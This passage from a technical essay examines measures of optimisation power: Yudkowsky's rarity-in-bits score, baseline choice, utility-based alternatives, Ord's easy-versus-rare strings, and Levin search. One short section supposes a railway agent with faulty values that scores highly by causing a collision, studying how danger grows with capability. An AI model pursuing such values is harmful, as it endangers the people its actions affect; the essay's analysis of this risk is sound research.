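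Using probabilities doesn't remove the difference between the two printers, however. Somebody typing digits at random would produce twenty zeros far more rarely than ten, so 66.4 bits correctly measures how rare twenty zeros are. Whether such an easy task should score so high is a separate question, about how well rarity indicates difficulty.

Biologists use the same formula under another name, and their scores also depend on the outcome space. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) describes "functional information", a measure that Jack Szostak and colleagues introduced. One chooses a function, such as speeding up a certain chemical reaction, finds the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well as a given molecule does, and takes minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction. An RNA strand of ten units, each of four possible kinds,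 has 4<sup>10</sup> or about a million possible sequences. If 64 of them, including the given strand's own, performed the function at least as well as that strand, it would score 14 bits. The single best sequence would score 20 bits, the maximum for strands of that length. Longer strands have a higher maximum.

An enzyme with a high score for one reaction scores at or near zero for most others, so the score describes a molecule and a function together. If no configuration performs the function, the score is undefined. The greatest limitation is that calculating the score requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform, which nobody knows for most systems of interest. Finding one sequence that works gives little idea of how many others would work equally well. Yudkowsky accepted the same limitation for his own measure. He regarded it as a standard to aim at, since nobody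 can compute it exactly for most real problems.

### Where the baseline comes from

The baseline is supposed to describe what would have happened without optimisation, but it is hard to say what that means. Armstrong examined the statement that eight outcomes are equally likely and that an optimiser can bring about the second best. If an outcome is a complete state of the world, it includes the fact that the optimiser exists. The eight worlds *without* the optimiser may be equally likely, but seven of the eight worlds *with* it are impossible, because it would prevent them. To apply the formula, a judge has to match each world in one set with a world in the other that is "the same apart from the optimiser", and seven of the eight pairs match a possible world with an impossible one.

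To get around this problem, Armstrong considered describing outcomes more coarsely. "The room is tidy" can be true whether or not a robot exists, so it can have a probability in both cases. But the description leaves out everything else the robot did, such as breaking a vase, and somebody has to decide that the vase doesn't count.

Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, found a related difficulty in an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score the friend, you might imagine a car that turns at random at every crossing, but you don't believe the car will move that way. You believe your friend is trying to reach the airport, so in every future you consider likely, the unpredictable turns lead there. To get the random car, you would have to forget your friend's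 purpose while remembering everything else, such as the streets and the traffic. Demski doubted that anyone could write a general procedure for this without including some way to detect agents. The measure would then only be useful for checking agents that had already been found.

Someone judging an optimiser usually knows which optimiser to judge, so this objection is less serious here than it is for a theory of what agents are. But even when we know the friend is the optimiser, "without optimisation" can mean several things. Suppose there are ten crossings with three ways to go at each, and only one sequence of turns gets you there in time. Compared with random turns, the friend scores 15.8 bits. If the alternative to the friend is a taxi that would have been on time nine times out of ten, the score is 0.15 bits. If the alternative is a car with no driver, the chance of arriving is zero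 and there is no finite score.

These differences explain the complaint, raised earlier about the taco in the desert, that choosing the default probabilities is the entire problem. Another commenter in the same discussion objected to using probabilities at all, because surprise depends on what one knows. If you wrote the program yourself and know exactly where it will end up, its success doesn't surprise you. By this measure, the better you understood the world, the less optimisation there would be in it.

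The reply was that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present, whatever the judge believes about whether one is. One participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the judge thinks the room would have only a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot earns 11 bits for tidying it. Knowing in advance that the robot would succeed doesn't change the score, because that knowledge isn't part of the baseline. But if the judge learns that the owner is less likely to tidy up, and the chance falls to one in 4,096, the robot earns 12 bits.

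This answers the complaint about knowledge, but not the complaint about the choice of default. The score is always relative to a prior, the probabilities somebody assigns before seeing the result. One defender argued that this is unavoidable, because a measure without an explicit prior would contain a hidden one and only appear objective. That seems right, but the prior's influence is limited. If one result ranks above another, its score is at least as high under *every* baseline, since fewer outcomes can match it. Two people with different baselines can therefore disagree about how far apart two solutions to the same problem are, but not about which is better. The effect of an error in the baseline is also predictable. Getting a probability wrong by a factor of two changes the score by one bit, and getting it wrong by a factor of a thousand changes it by about ten. The choice of baseline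 causes the most trouble when comparing results from different problems.

If the situation can be repeated, experiments can replace some of the guesswork. The defender of the robot example suggested setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, but two trials are far too few to support a high score. If the room stays untidy in 300 trials without the robot, the chance of its becoming tidy on its own is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, which supports a score of at least 6.6 bits. Supporting 11 bits this way would take about 6,100 trials. Most claims of 20 or 30 bits must therefore rely on a model of the problem, such as the assumption that every sequence of digits is equally likely, because nobody can run enough trials to observe such rare events.

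### What the judge has to write down

Another person can check a score only if the judge records the choices behind it. The judge also has to set the preference ordering before seeing the result. Otherwise, anyone could look at the sequence produced by thirty coin tosses, claim that a mind wanted exactly that one, and give it a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky's rule that an attributed preference must help to predict behaviour excludes this, but it would not exclude a preference for thirty heads stated in advance.

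The record also has to say what the optimiser consists of and how long it ran. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Tyler pointed out that a program which tries every possibility gets one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, its hardware and its power supply, and that there is no such thing as the optimisation power of an algorithm by itself. For the robot, a usable record might look like this:

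| What to record | Entry for the tidying robot |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | One robot with its software and one full battery, running for three hours |
| Preference ordering | Tidy ranks above untidy; the judge wrote this down before the trial |
| Outcome space | Tidy (nothing on the floor at noon) or untidy (anything else); breakages don't count |
| Baseline distribution | The same room and mess without the robot, with the owner free to tidy: tidy 1/2,048, untidy 2,047/2,048 |
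| Source of the probabilities | The judge's estimate from knowing the owner, with no trials |
| Result and score | Tidy, 11 bits |

Anyone who disputes the 11 bits can now point to the line they disagree with. If the owner in fact tidies the room every other morning, the baseline becomes one half and the robot's score drops to one bit. If the robot succeeds only some of the time, we need another entry for how often it fails. A judge who thinks a nearly tidy room is worth almost as much as a tidy one will need more than a ranking of outcomes.

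## Whether the score should count how much better the solution is

If the only outcomes are tidy and untidy, a robot that leaves one sock on the floor scores zero bits, though most owners would be nearly as pleased with it as with a perfect robot. Armstrong was worried about the opposite case, a very high score for very little gain. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he wrote that an AI "is not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better. Ten thousand bits is about what 500 independent one-in-a-million successes would score together.

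A reader replied that if such a rare solution is barely better, "the universe doesn't allow much optimization in that direction", and that the measure has the merit of keeping this separate from the solver's ability. Another reader gave the example of a problem whose solutions all have values between 0 and 1, with half worth at least 0.99, so that one bit is enough to get 0.99. A solver with 100 further bits finds a solution that only one candidate in 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> can match, but gains at most another 0.01. If the same solver worked on a battery, and each extra bit added a day to its life, the 100 bits would add 100 days.

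This seems right as a defence of the measure, because the solver is the same in both problems. But Armstrong was asking what to fear, and he was also right that a solver stuck with the first problem can't do much with its ability. The second reader added that one may not know how value relates to rarity without fully solving the problem, so it is risky to assume in advance that further bits will be worthless. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, argues that most of the achievable value probably lies in a narrow range of feasible outcomes. If so, the future is like the battery problem.

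Alex Altair, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), described two more things that a ranking leaves out. Suppose two optimisers reach outcomes of equal utility, with the same share of outcomes above them, so that they get the same score in bits. The second looks less impressive if the outcomes above its own are enormously better, because it missed so much, and more impressive if the outcomes below are enormously worse, because it avoided disaster. The values of the best and worst outcomes are again facts about the problem, but they matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to run a longer search.

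### Gambles

A ranking is enough to compare two solvers that each reach one outcome for certain. It can fail when results vary. Armstrong took eight equally likely outcomes, numbered 0 to 7, whose utilities equal their numbers. Getting outcome 6 for certain scores two bits. An even chance of outcome 7 (three bits) or outcome 4 (one bit) also averages two bits. He then changed the utilities without changing the order:

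| Utilities | Outcome 6 for certain | Even chance of 7 or 4 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 | 6 | 5.5 | Outcome 6 |
| Outcome 7 raised to ten trillion | 6 | About 5 trillion | The gamble |
| Outcome 6 also raised, to ten trillion minus one | About 10 trillion | About 5 trillion | Outcome 6 |

Both options score two bits in every row, so we can't choose between them by averaging bits. Armstrong also tried treating every possible gamble as an outcome, with a uniform baseline over all of them. Certainty of the best outcome then has an infinite score, since no other gamble matches it. If a gamble's score were still an average of its outcomes' scores, a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the best outcome, and otherwise the *worst*, would have an infinite score too. A reader pointed out that one can avoid averaging by measuring what share of all gambles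 have at least as high an expected utility, which works but requires utilities.

Utilities get their meaning from gambles, as at the railway junction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that makes this precise. An agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if it can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, has no sudden jumps in its preferences, and keeps its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third one.

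A reader of Armstrong's post illustrated the point with an investor who wants to maximise either money or the logarithm of money. The two goals rank guaranteed sums identically, but they can favour different choices when there is risk, as when the investor must choose between a guaranteed $100,000 and an even chance of $1,000,000 or $1,000. An investor maximising average dollars would take the gamble, which averages $500,500. One maximising the average logarithm would take the guaranteed sum, because its base-ten logarithm is 5 and the gamble's averages 4.5.

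*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes this an objection to judging optimisers by rankings at all. It compares two agents. The first reaches the best state half the time and the third-best state half the time. The second reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second agent does far better, averaging 8.9 against the first's 5.5. Lowering the second-best state's value from 9 to 2 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the second agent's average falls to 2.0, far below the first's 5.5.

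One could use the scores in bits as the values. With four equally likely states these are 2, 1, 0.42 and 0, and the first agent wins by 1.21 to 0.99. But this makes the best agent the one with the highest expected reward, as noted in the essay, and the ranking was supposed to avoid using expected reward. A judge who averages bits has adopted a utility function without choosing it, one in which the step from second-best to best is always worth one bit, whether the best state is a cure for a disease or a slightly cleaner window.

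The same trouble arises over time, as when an agent lets things get worse for a while and then improves them. The agent passes through many states, and their ranks have no meaningful average, so a judge can only pick out the worst, the best, the median or some other position in the order. Altair replied in a comment that he never combines states over time, because the quality of the later state makes the earlier ones irrelevant.

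Altair has defended the bare ranking more generally. In his *Draft introduction to optimization* he defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, and in the discussion there he accepts that "how bad" a state is has no meaning under this definition. One can add numerical values that agree with the ordering, but he hasn't needed them. He thinks utilities belong to agents, which, unlike natural selection, have to choose between actions with uncertain results.

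Altair works with systems that follow one fixed course, so the case of the two agents with mixed results never comes up. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* counters that most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice. Both points seem correct, because natural selection can operate without a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, but someone comparing two unreliable solvers often needs one. The ranking alone is still enough if the first solver is at least as likely as the second to reach *each* rank or better, because it then does at least as well under every utility function that fits the ranking.

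### Putting utilities into the formula

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that depends on how much better one outcome is than another. It started from an example with three outcomes. Getting the second best should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits in both cases if the outcomes are equally likely. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, must also leave a replacement measure unchanged.

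The first proposal measures each utility from the worst outcome, *w*, and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

```
OP(x) = −log2 [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over y at least as good as x ]
              [ ------------------------------------------------- ]
              [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y                   ]
```

Adding a constant to every outcome's value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change the score, because the constant cancels in the subtraction and the multiplier in the division. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best outcome scores −log2(10/19), or 0.93 bits. The second-best outcome scores zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum and the two sums are therefore equal. It would also score zero if it were worth 1, so the proposal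 fails the example that motivated it.

It also fails when one outcome is worth far more than the others. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion, nearly all of the baseline's expected utility comes from that outcome, so the ratio is close to one and someone who reaches it scores almost nothing.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejected the proposal for a different reason, its dependence on the worst outcome. Adding an outcome with zero probability and a terrible utility changes the score, even though nothing else has changed. The formula raises the score, although the post describes it as becoming arbitrarily low. For example, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the three above raises the best outcome's score from 0.93 to 1.58 bits. Measured from −1,000, the utilities 0, 9 and 10 are nearly equal, so the differences between them barely affect the score, which approaches Yudkowsky's.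 The proposal still fails, because a catastrophe that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

The second idea came from the researcher John Wentworth, who linked utility to the length of descriptions. An efficient code uses short strings for common things and long ones for rare things, as Morse code does with letters. Wentworth imagined a code designed for a world in which good states are common. A builder's code, for example, would have a short string for a finished house and a long one for a pile of timber, so building the house would shorten the description of the world. If the code assigns a state of utility *u* a probability proportional to 2<sup>u</sup>, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average description length. *Math for AI safety* uses the same logarithm to translate between an agent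 with a utility function and an agent with a target distribution.

The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a scale. If three states have utilities 0, 1 and 2, their descriptions have lengths of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so moving from the worst to the best saves two bits. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits. The same move now saves four bits, because each bit is just one unit of utility.

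One commenter thought the scale of a system's utilities might be real, because actual systems choose good options more often without always choosing the best, and the scale could represent how large a difference has to be before they act on it. Someone replied by asking where this scale would come from. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) fit it to the system's behaviour.

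In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model predicts that the mouse chooses each direction with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times that direction's utility, and β is set to the value that gives the best predictions. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more goal-directed after the doubling, because the model would predict its moves better.

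MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal explains behaviour. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), and one that always does scores 0.69 nats (1 bit). The score doesn't depend on how much the cheese is worth. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats, since its behaviour is just as predictable. The measure is useful for detecting an optimiser, but it doesn't show how much the optimiser gained.

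In 2012 Altair proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the absolute value of expected utility. An optimiser of constant power would then make expected utility grow exponentially, which he thought natural for processes that can improve themselves. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant doesn't change this measure, but adding a constant does. A rise from 100 to 110 is 10%, but if 900 is added to every utility, the same rise is from 1,000 to 1,010, which is only 1%. Altair suggested that there might be a true zero, the position of an optimiser that has no resources and so can't do anything. But an optimiser without resources may still have high utility. Someone who wants a forest left alone, for example, may be perfectly satisfied without owning anything.

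A commenter on Altair's post had the better idea of measuring the gain in standard deviations of the baseline's utilities. In Armstrong's example with utilities 0 to 7, the best outcome is 1.53 standard deviations above average and outcome 6 is 1.09 above. If the best outcome's utility is raised to ten trillion, it is 2.65 above and outcome 6 is 0.38 below, which might be how someone who just missed ten trillion would see outcome 6. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change these scores.

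A solution that is many standard deviations above the average must also be rare, so it can't score hardly any bits. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, an outcome *k* standard deviations above the average must score at least log2(1 + *k*²) bits. Ten standard deviations therefore imply at least 6.7 bits. But a high score in bits doesn't imply a large gain in standard deviations. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no solution is more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, even one that scores 10,000 bits. Armstrong's AI that is not to be feared, with many bits but little gain, could therefore easily exist.

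### Why the conditions lead back to expected utility

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), stopped trying out formulas and asked what a good one would have to satisfy. It compares the baseline distribution with the distribution that an action brings about, and sets seven conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
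3. Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. If expected utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. The score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, in the same proportions.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last condition is informal. It says that a measure should not depend on impossible catastrophes and should lead to new insights, as Claude Shannon's measure of information did for probability. Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an even chance of the worst or the best has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

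The impossibility result is that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is expected utility with a new zero and unit, which seems to rule out the seventh. By condition 6, the score of a distribution is the average of the scores of single outcomes. By condition 5, those averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two sets of outcome scores whose averages rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, so the scores of single outcomes are utilities. Condition 4 sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility, leaving only the unit to be chosen.

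At the railway junction where a coin toss sets each switch, the baseline's expected value is 0.5. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst states, both trains running straight scores 0.44, a turn by train 2 scores 0.22, a turn by train 1 scores −0.11, and the collision scores −0.56. The unit could also be the standard deviation. *Optimisation Measures* says that some cleverly chosen unit might still be interesting, but calls the result moderately strong evidence against this.

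A commenter objected to conditions 4 and 5. Suppose you want to maximise your income, and a menial job pays more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The commenter asked why the robbery should take less optimisation power than the job. The reply conceded that a measure of how *difficult* a result is to achieve would be very reasonable. It defended the conditions by suggesting that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, and that how desirable a result is may indicate how many options somebody had.

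This objection explains the result better than the proof does. A score that must rise with expected utility measures how good the outcome is, so it is not surprising that the proof arrives at expected utility. The replies under the post include a concession that conditions 4 and 5 could probably be dropped, given an argument about what the measure is for.

*Optimisation Measures* drops condition 6, following a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the baseline, regardless of the action's goal. The score is the *smallest* disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility, and it is negative if expected utility falls. If a robot tidies the room and also repaints the ceiling, the repainting doesn't raise its score, because tidying alone would have achieved as much expected utility.

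The post measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mroueh used for language models. Its value depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. In the room example, the baseline chance of the room being tidy is one in 2,048. With the post's order, from the baseline to the new distribution, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time scores 6.6 bits and one that never fails has an infinite score. With the order reversed, they score 10.8 and 11 bits, and the perfect robot's score agrees with Yudkowsky's.

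The second order seems preferable for that reason. In either order, the score handles gambles and doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. But like the divergence itself, it can't score a single solution.

### Choosing by purpose

A solution's rarity is a better guide to the solver's ability than the size of the gain, provided that the results are certain enough to rank and that rare solutions are hard to find. The size of the gain would only add information about the problem. When results are uncertain, the judge needs a utility function, but only to rank mixtures of results.

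Judging how much a solution matters requires knowing how much it gains. A score in standard deviations doesn't measure this, because it is relative to one problem. Yudkowsky's switch that saves the world scores one standard deviation above average, the same as a switch that turns on a porch light. To say that the first matters more, one has to measure both with the same utility function, in lives, money or whatever people care about. That is a measure of impact, and it is better to report it separately than to mix it into a score for ability.

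Cross and colleagues point out that if value has no upper limit, an optimiser could achieve a high expected value by putting nearly all the probability on worthless states and a tiny probability on ever more valuable ones. For example, a 1/*k* chance of getting *k*² has an expected value of *k*, which grows without limit as the chance of success shrinks towards zero. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such gambles. The problem disappears if values have a floor and a ceiling. If nothing is worth more than 1, an expected value of 0.999 leaves at most a 1% chance of ending at 0.9 or below.

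How dangerous an optimiser is depends on a further choice, namely *whose* utility to count. Cross and colleagues imagine a railway agent that values three of the four junction states exactly as people do but gives the collision, which people value at 0, a value of 1. By its own ordering, the agent scores two bits for causing a crash. An agent that shares people's values scores the same two bits for letting both trains through. With the Boltzmann optimiser and a coin-toss start, the expected value *to people* comes out like this:

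| Optimising power (*k*) | Agent that shares people's values | Agent that values the collision most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Without limit | 0.90 | 0 |

At *k* = 1 the faulty agent is barely worse than a coin toss, and an inspector might not notice anything wrong. The same increase in power that makes the other agent useful makes this one harmful, so judging the danger requires knowing both how able the agent is and what people stand to lose if it achieves its goal.

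## Why equally rare solutions can be unequally hard to find

A high score for rarity is good evidence of ability only if rare solutions are hard to find, and some are very easy. The philosopher Toby Ord gave Yudkowsky the clearest example in 2008, in comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* and on a later post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Ord described two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones.

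One task is to write a string of 10,000,000 bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Another task is to write a string of the same length that sounds like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Ord estimated that millions of times as many strings would qualify, but a factor of a million lowers the score by only about 20 bits. The song takes far more work than the uniform string, which a few lines of code can produce, even though the uniform string is rarer and so scores higher.

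Ord also asked about a string that encodes the answer to a large travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. He considered a case where only two strings are correct, which could easily happen because the shortest trip is equally short in reverse. If the string also has ten million bits, it is exactly as rare as the uniform string but far harder to find.

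A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gave a smaller pair of examples in 2012, subtraction and Boolean satisfiability. Subtraction means finding a number *y* such that *x* + *y* = *z*. Boolean satisfiability means finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true only when A is false and B is true. Suppose *y* can be any number of 100 binary digits, and the formula has 100 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess then has one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of solving either problem, so both answers score 100 bits. Subtraction takes about a hundred small steps, but trying every setting of the variables at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and in 2012 nobody knew a method that was fast for every formula.

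The commenter complained that the measure makes a pocket calculator as powerful as a machine that solves satisfiability. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that scheduling flights, laying out microchips and packing boxes are all versions of the same underlying problem, so a fast method for one gives a fast method for the rest. Satisfiability belongs to this group, so a machine that solves it fast could also solve the others fast, but a calculator's ability to subtract doesn't help with any of them.

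Some formulas, however, are easy to solve. Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, mentions how well satisfiability programs work in practice. A formula such as "A and not B and C", continued through 100 variables, also has exactly one solution, and anyone can read it off. So even two satisfiability problems with equally rare solutions can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the objection to it

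Yudkowsky accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he didn't accept that this was a fault in his measure. His answer to Ord went roughly like this:

1. The uniform string looks easy because a short program for it comes to mind at once. Inventing that program is also work, but people do it without noticing.
2. A solver that failed to see the pattern might struggle with every bit, and the same solver might find it very easy to sing MP3 files.
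3. If a solver tries random strings, and a tester it can't look inside accepts or rejects each one, the uniform string is the *harder* task, because fewer strings pass.
4. The difference Ord noticed therefore lies one level up, in how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space.

Yudkowsky called Ord's task the "alternating-bits problem", which is the opposite of what Ord described. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because there are also exactly two alternating strings.

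Another commenter objected to the third step, arguing that Ord had stated the rule openly and that hiding it behind a yes-or-no tester creates a different problem. The commenter said that if the tester instead gave grades from bad to good, the uniform string would again be much easier to find than the song.

An example supports the commenter. Suppose the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits differ, which is about five million for a random string. At each position in turn, the solver flips that bit and every bit after it. This can change only whether that bit differs from the one before it, so the solver keeps the flip if the count falls and undoes it if the count rises. After about ten million tests, all the bits match. Random guessing would need an average of 2<sup>9,999,999</sup> tries, a number with about three million digits.

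Grades help much less with the song. Nearly all random strings are noise or won't play at all, so they would get the lowest grade, and changing a few bits wouldn't raise it. But this depends on what the grades measure. If the tester counted how many bits match one particular recording, the solver could copy that recording in about ten million tests.

*The Agent Capability Problem* (2025) usefully describes the difference by separating the information a solver needs from the information it gains from each action. Identifying the uniform string takes 9,999,999 bits. Each flip in the worked case supplies one bit, whereas a yes-or-no answer about a random string supplies almost none. However, the paper's formula doesn't suit rare solutions. It measures the information needed as the uncertainty about whether a given candidate is acceptable, which is greatest when half of the candidates are. If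 only one candidate in 1,024 is acceptable, the formula gives 0.011 bits, because any given candidate will almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky's formula gives ten bits, which is more sensible here.

The commenter seems right that Yudkowsky changed the problem. Yudkowsky's third step also depends on the solver guessing at random. A solver that tried the simplest strings first would probably submit all zeros on its first attempt and pass, even with the yes-or-no tester. But Yudkowsky was right that how easy a search is depends on what the solver knows and how it searches. Ord was right that rarity alone doesn't show how hard a solution was to find, and this matters most for judging ability. Yudkowsky largely conceded this when he said that what people find impressive has to be built *out of* optimisation power and is more complicated.

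### Hills and neighbours

A commenter called David had raised the same difficulty using the example of a landscape where higher ground is better. An optimiser that climbs a single hill seems less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if the two landscapes are the same size and a random choice is equally likely to hit either summit.

In a landscape of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with one highest square, finding that square scores 19.9 bits whatever the shape of the land. If there is a single smooth hill, a climber who keeps stepping to a higher neighbouring square reaches the top in fewer than 2,000 steps from anywhere. If there are 10,000 hills of equal width, most climbs end on the wrong summit, and a climber who restarts from a random square each time needs 10,000 climbs on average. If each square's height is unrelated to its neighbours' heights, climbing doesn't help,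 and searching the squares one by one takes about half a million checks on average.

Yudkowsky replied that David was measuring effort, and that which designs count as neighbours depends on the searcher. Natural selection makes small changes to DNA, so designs that are close together for a human engineer may be far apart for evolution. Even on a smooth slope, he wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, natural selection would move slowly, while a human would use the slope and its curvature to jump ahead. He asked which of the two searchers showed the "inherent easiness" of the space.

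The uniform string shows how much the available moves matter. Suppose the solver can flip only one bit at a time and has reached a string of five million zeros followed by five million ones. Only one adjacent pair is wrong, but no single flip improves the count. Flipping a bit next to the boundary just moves the boundary by one place. If the boundary moves left or right at random, it takes an average of 25 trillion moves to reach either end. The solver that can flip a bit together with all the bits after it needs only one move, although the strings and their grades are the same.

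*Landscape encodings enhance optimization* (2011) reports evidence from molecular biology that moves that leave the grade unchanged can help an evolving population, which may drift a long way without getting worse until it finds a way up. Some designers of evolutionary programs prefer to keep all the encodings of the same solution close together, which gives up the advantage of long drifts. The number of hills therefore depends partly on the problem and partly on how somebody has chosen to represent it.

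David then suggested defining power relative to a class of landscapes. Averaged over all landscapes of a given size, an optimiser that gets stuck on the first summit it reaches would score lower than one that can cross a valley. This is an improvement, because a single hill can't show the difference between them.

### Counting trials and steps

The simplest measure of difficulty is the average number of random trials until one succeeds. It requires no assumptions about the searcher's method, which is why Yudkowsky took random selection as his base case. But it is only the rarity score in another form, so by this measure the uniform string is harder to find than the song.

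One can also count the trials a real solver needs. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026), a study of language models on search problems of increasing size, converts a success rate into an "effective branching factor". Suppose a solver has 100 trials and finds a good answer half the time. Independent guesses would match that if each had about a one in 145 chance of success, so the branching factor is about 145. If only one candidate in a million is good, random guessing would have a factor of a million. The ratio between the two factors measures how much better than chance the solver searched, here about 12.7 bits per trial.

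The study also proves a limit on success. If there are *N* equally plausible candidates for the best answer, the probability of naming the right one is at most

```
(bits of information gained about the answer + 1) / log2 N
```

To be right half the time, a solver needs at least nine bits of information when there are about a million candidates and at least 19 when there are about a trillion. With the larger number, it must either search for longer or learn more from each trial. This describes searchability fairly well, but a low branching factor may come from an easy search space or from a capable solver. Distinguishing the two requires trying several solvers on the same problem, or one solver on several problems.

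Another approach is to count the steps the best known algorithm takes. The uniform string takes about ten million steps, because the algorithm has to write out every bit. Subtraction takes about a hundred, and a hard formula may take astronomically many. This count agrees much better with ordinary judgement than rarity does. But the count changes whenever somebody discovers a better algorithm, so one from 2026 may be unfair to a solver who worked in 1990.

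A worse defect of counting steps is that it leaves out work done before the count begins. A computer that already has a song on its disk can copy it out in about ten million steps, as quickly as it can write ten million zeros. The two tasks therefore count as equally easy, because the work of composing the song is left out. Program length does distinguish them, since the copying program has to contain the whole song and is much longer than one that writes zeros.

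### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin combined program length and running time in a method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. Marcus Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both at half speed, and you will wait at most twice as long as if you had known. Levin search does this with every possible program:

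1. Set a time limit *T* of one step.
2. Run each program for at most *T* × 2<sup>−l</sup> steps, where *l* is its length in bits, and check any answer it produces.
3. If no answer passes, double *T* and repeat.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most one.

A program of length *l* that needs *t* steps, including the check, succeeds once *T* reaches 2<sup>l</sup> × *t*. Because the time limit doubles each round, the whole search takes at most about four times that. The logarithm of 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, and the smallest such sum over all programs that output *x* is the Levin complexity of *x*:

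```
Kt(x) = min [ length(p) + log2 time(p) ], over programs p that output x
```

Levin's paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), first published in 1984, states that trying answers in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor. The programs that generate the answers may read the problem statement, so a subtraction program can use *x* and *z*.

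Suppose the shortest program for the uniform string has 30 bits and runs for ten million steps. The running time adds 23 bits, so Kt is about 53. If a program that composes a pleasant song and encodes it as an MP3 file has at least 100,000 bits and runs for a billion steps, Kt is at least about 100,030.

| Measure of difficulty | Uniform string | Pleasant song |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials, on average | 2<sup>9,999,999</sup> | Fewer by a factor of millions |
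| Steps of the best known algorithm | About 10 million | About 10 million to copy one, far more to compose one |
| Kt, with the supposed program lengths | 53 bits | 100,030 bits |

Kt comes closest to what Yudkowsky meant by the difficulty of finding an algorithm. He said that the program for the uniform string appears "very quickly in the ordering of possible programs".

Kt also distinguishes subtraction from solving a hard formula. A 30-bit program that subtracts in 100 steps has a Kt of about 37. For a formula with no pattern, the program with the lowest Kt may be one that already contains the 100-bit answer and prints it, with a Kt of perhaps 110. Levin search then does little better than guessing. In general, if a problem has a single answer of *n* bits, its Kt can't be much more than *n*, because a program can always contain the answer. For such problems the rarity score is roughly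 an upper limit on the difficulty, which may be far lower.

A good satisfiability program might have 50,000 bits, so for one formula, guessing the answer takes fewer bits than finding the program. But the answers to 1,000 formulas total 100,000 bits, and the same program can solve them all. This supports Yudkowsky's remark, at the end of his reply to Ord, that it is more natural to talk about optimisation over several problems than over one.

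### What Levin search leaves out

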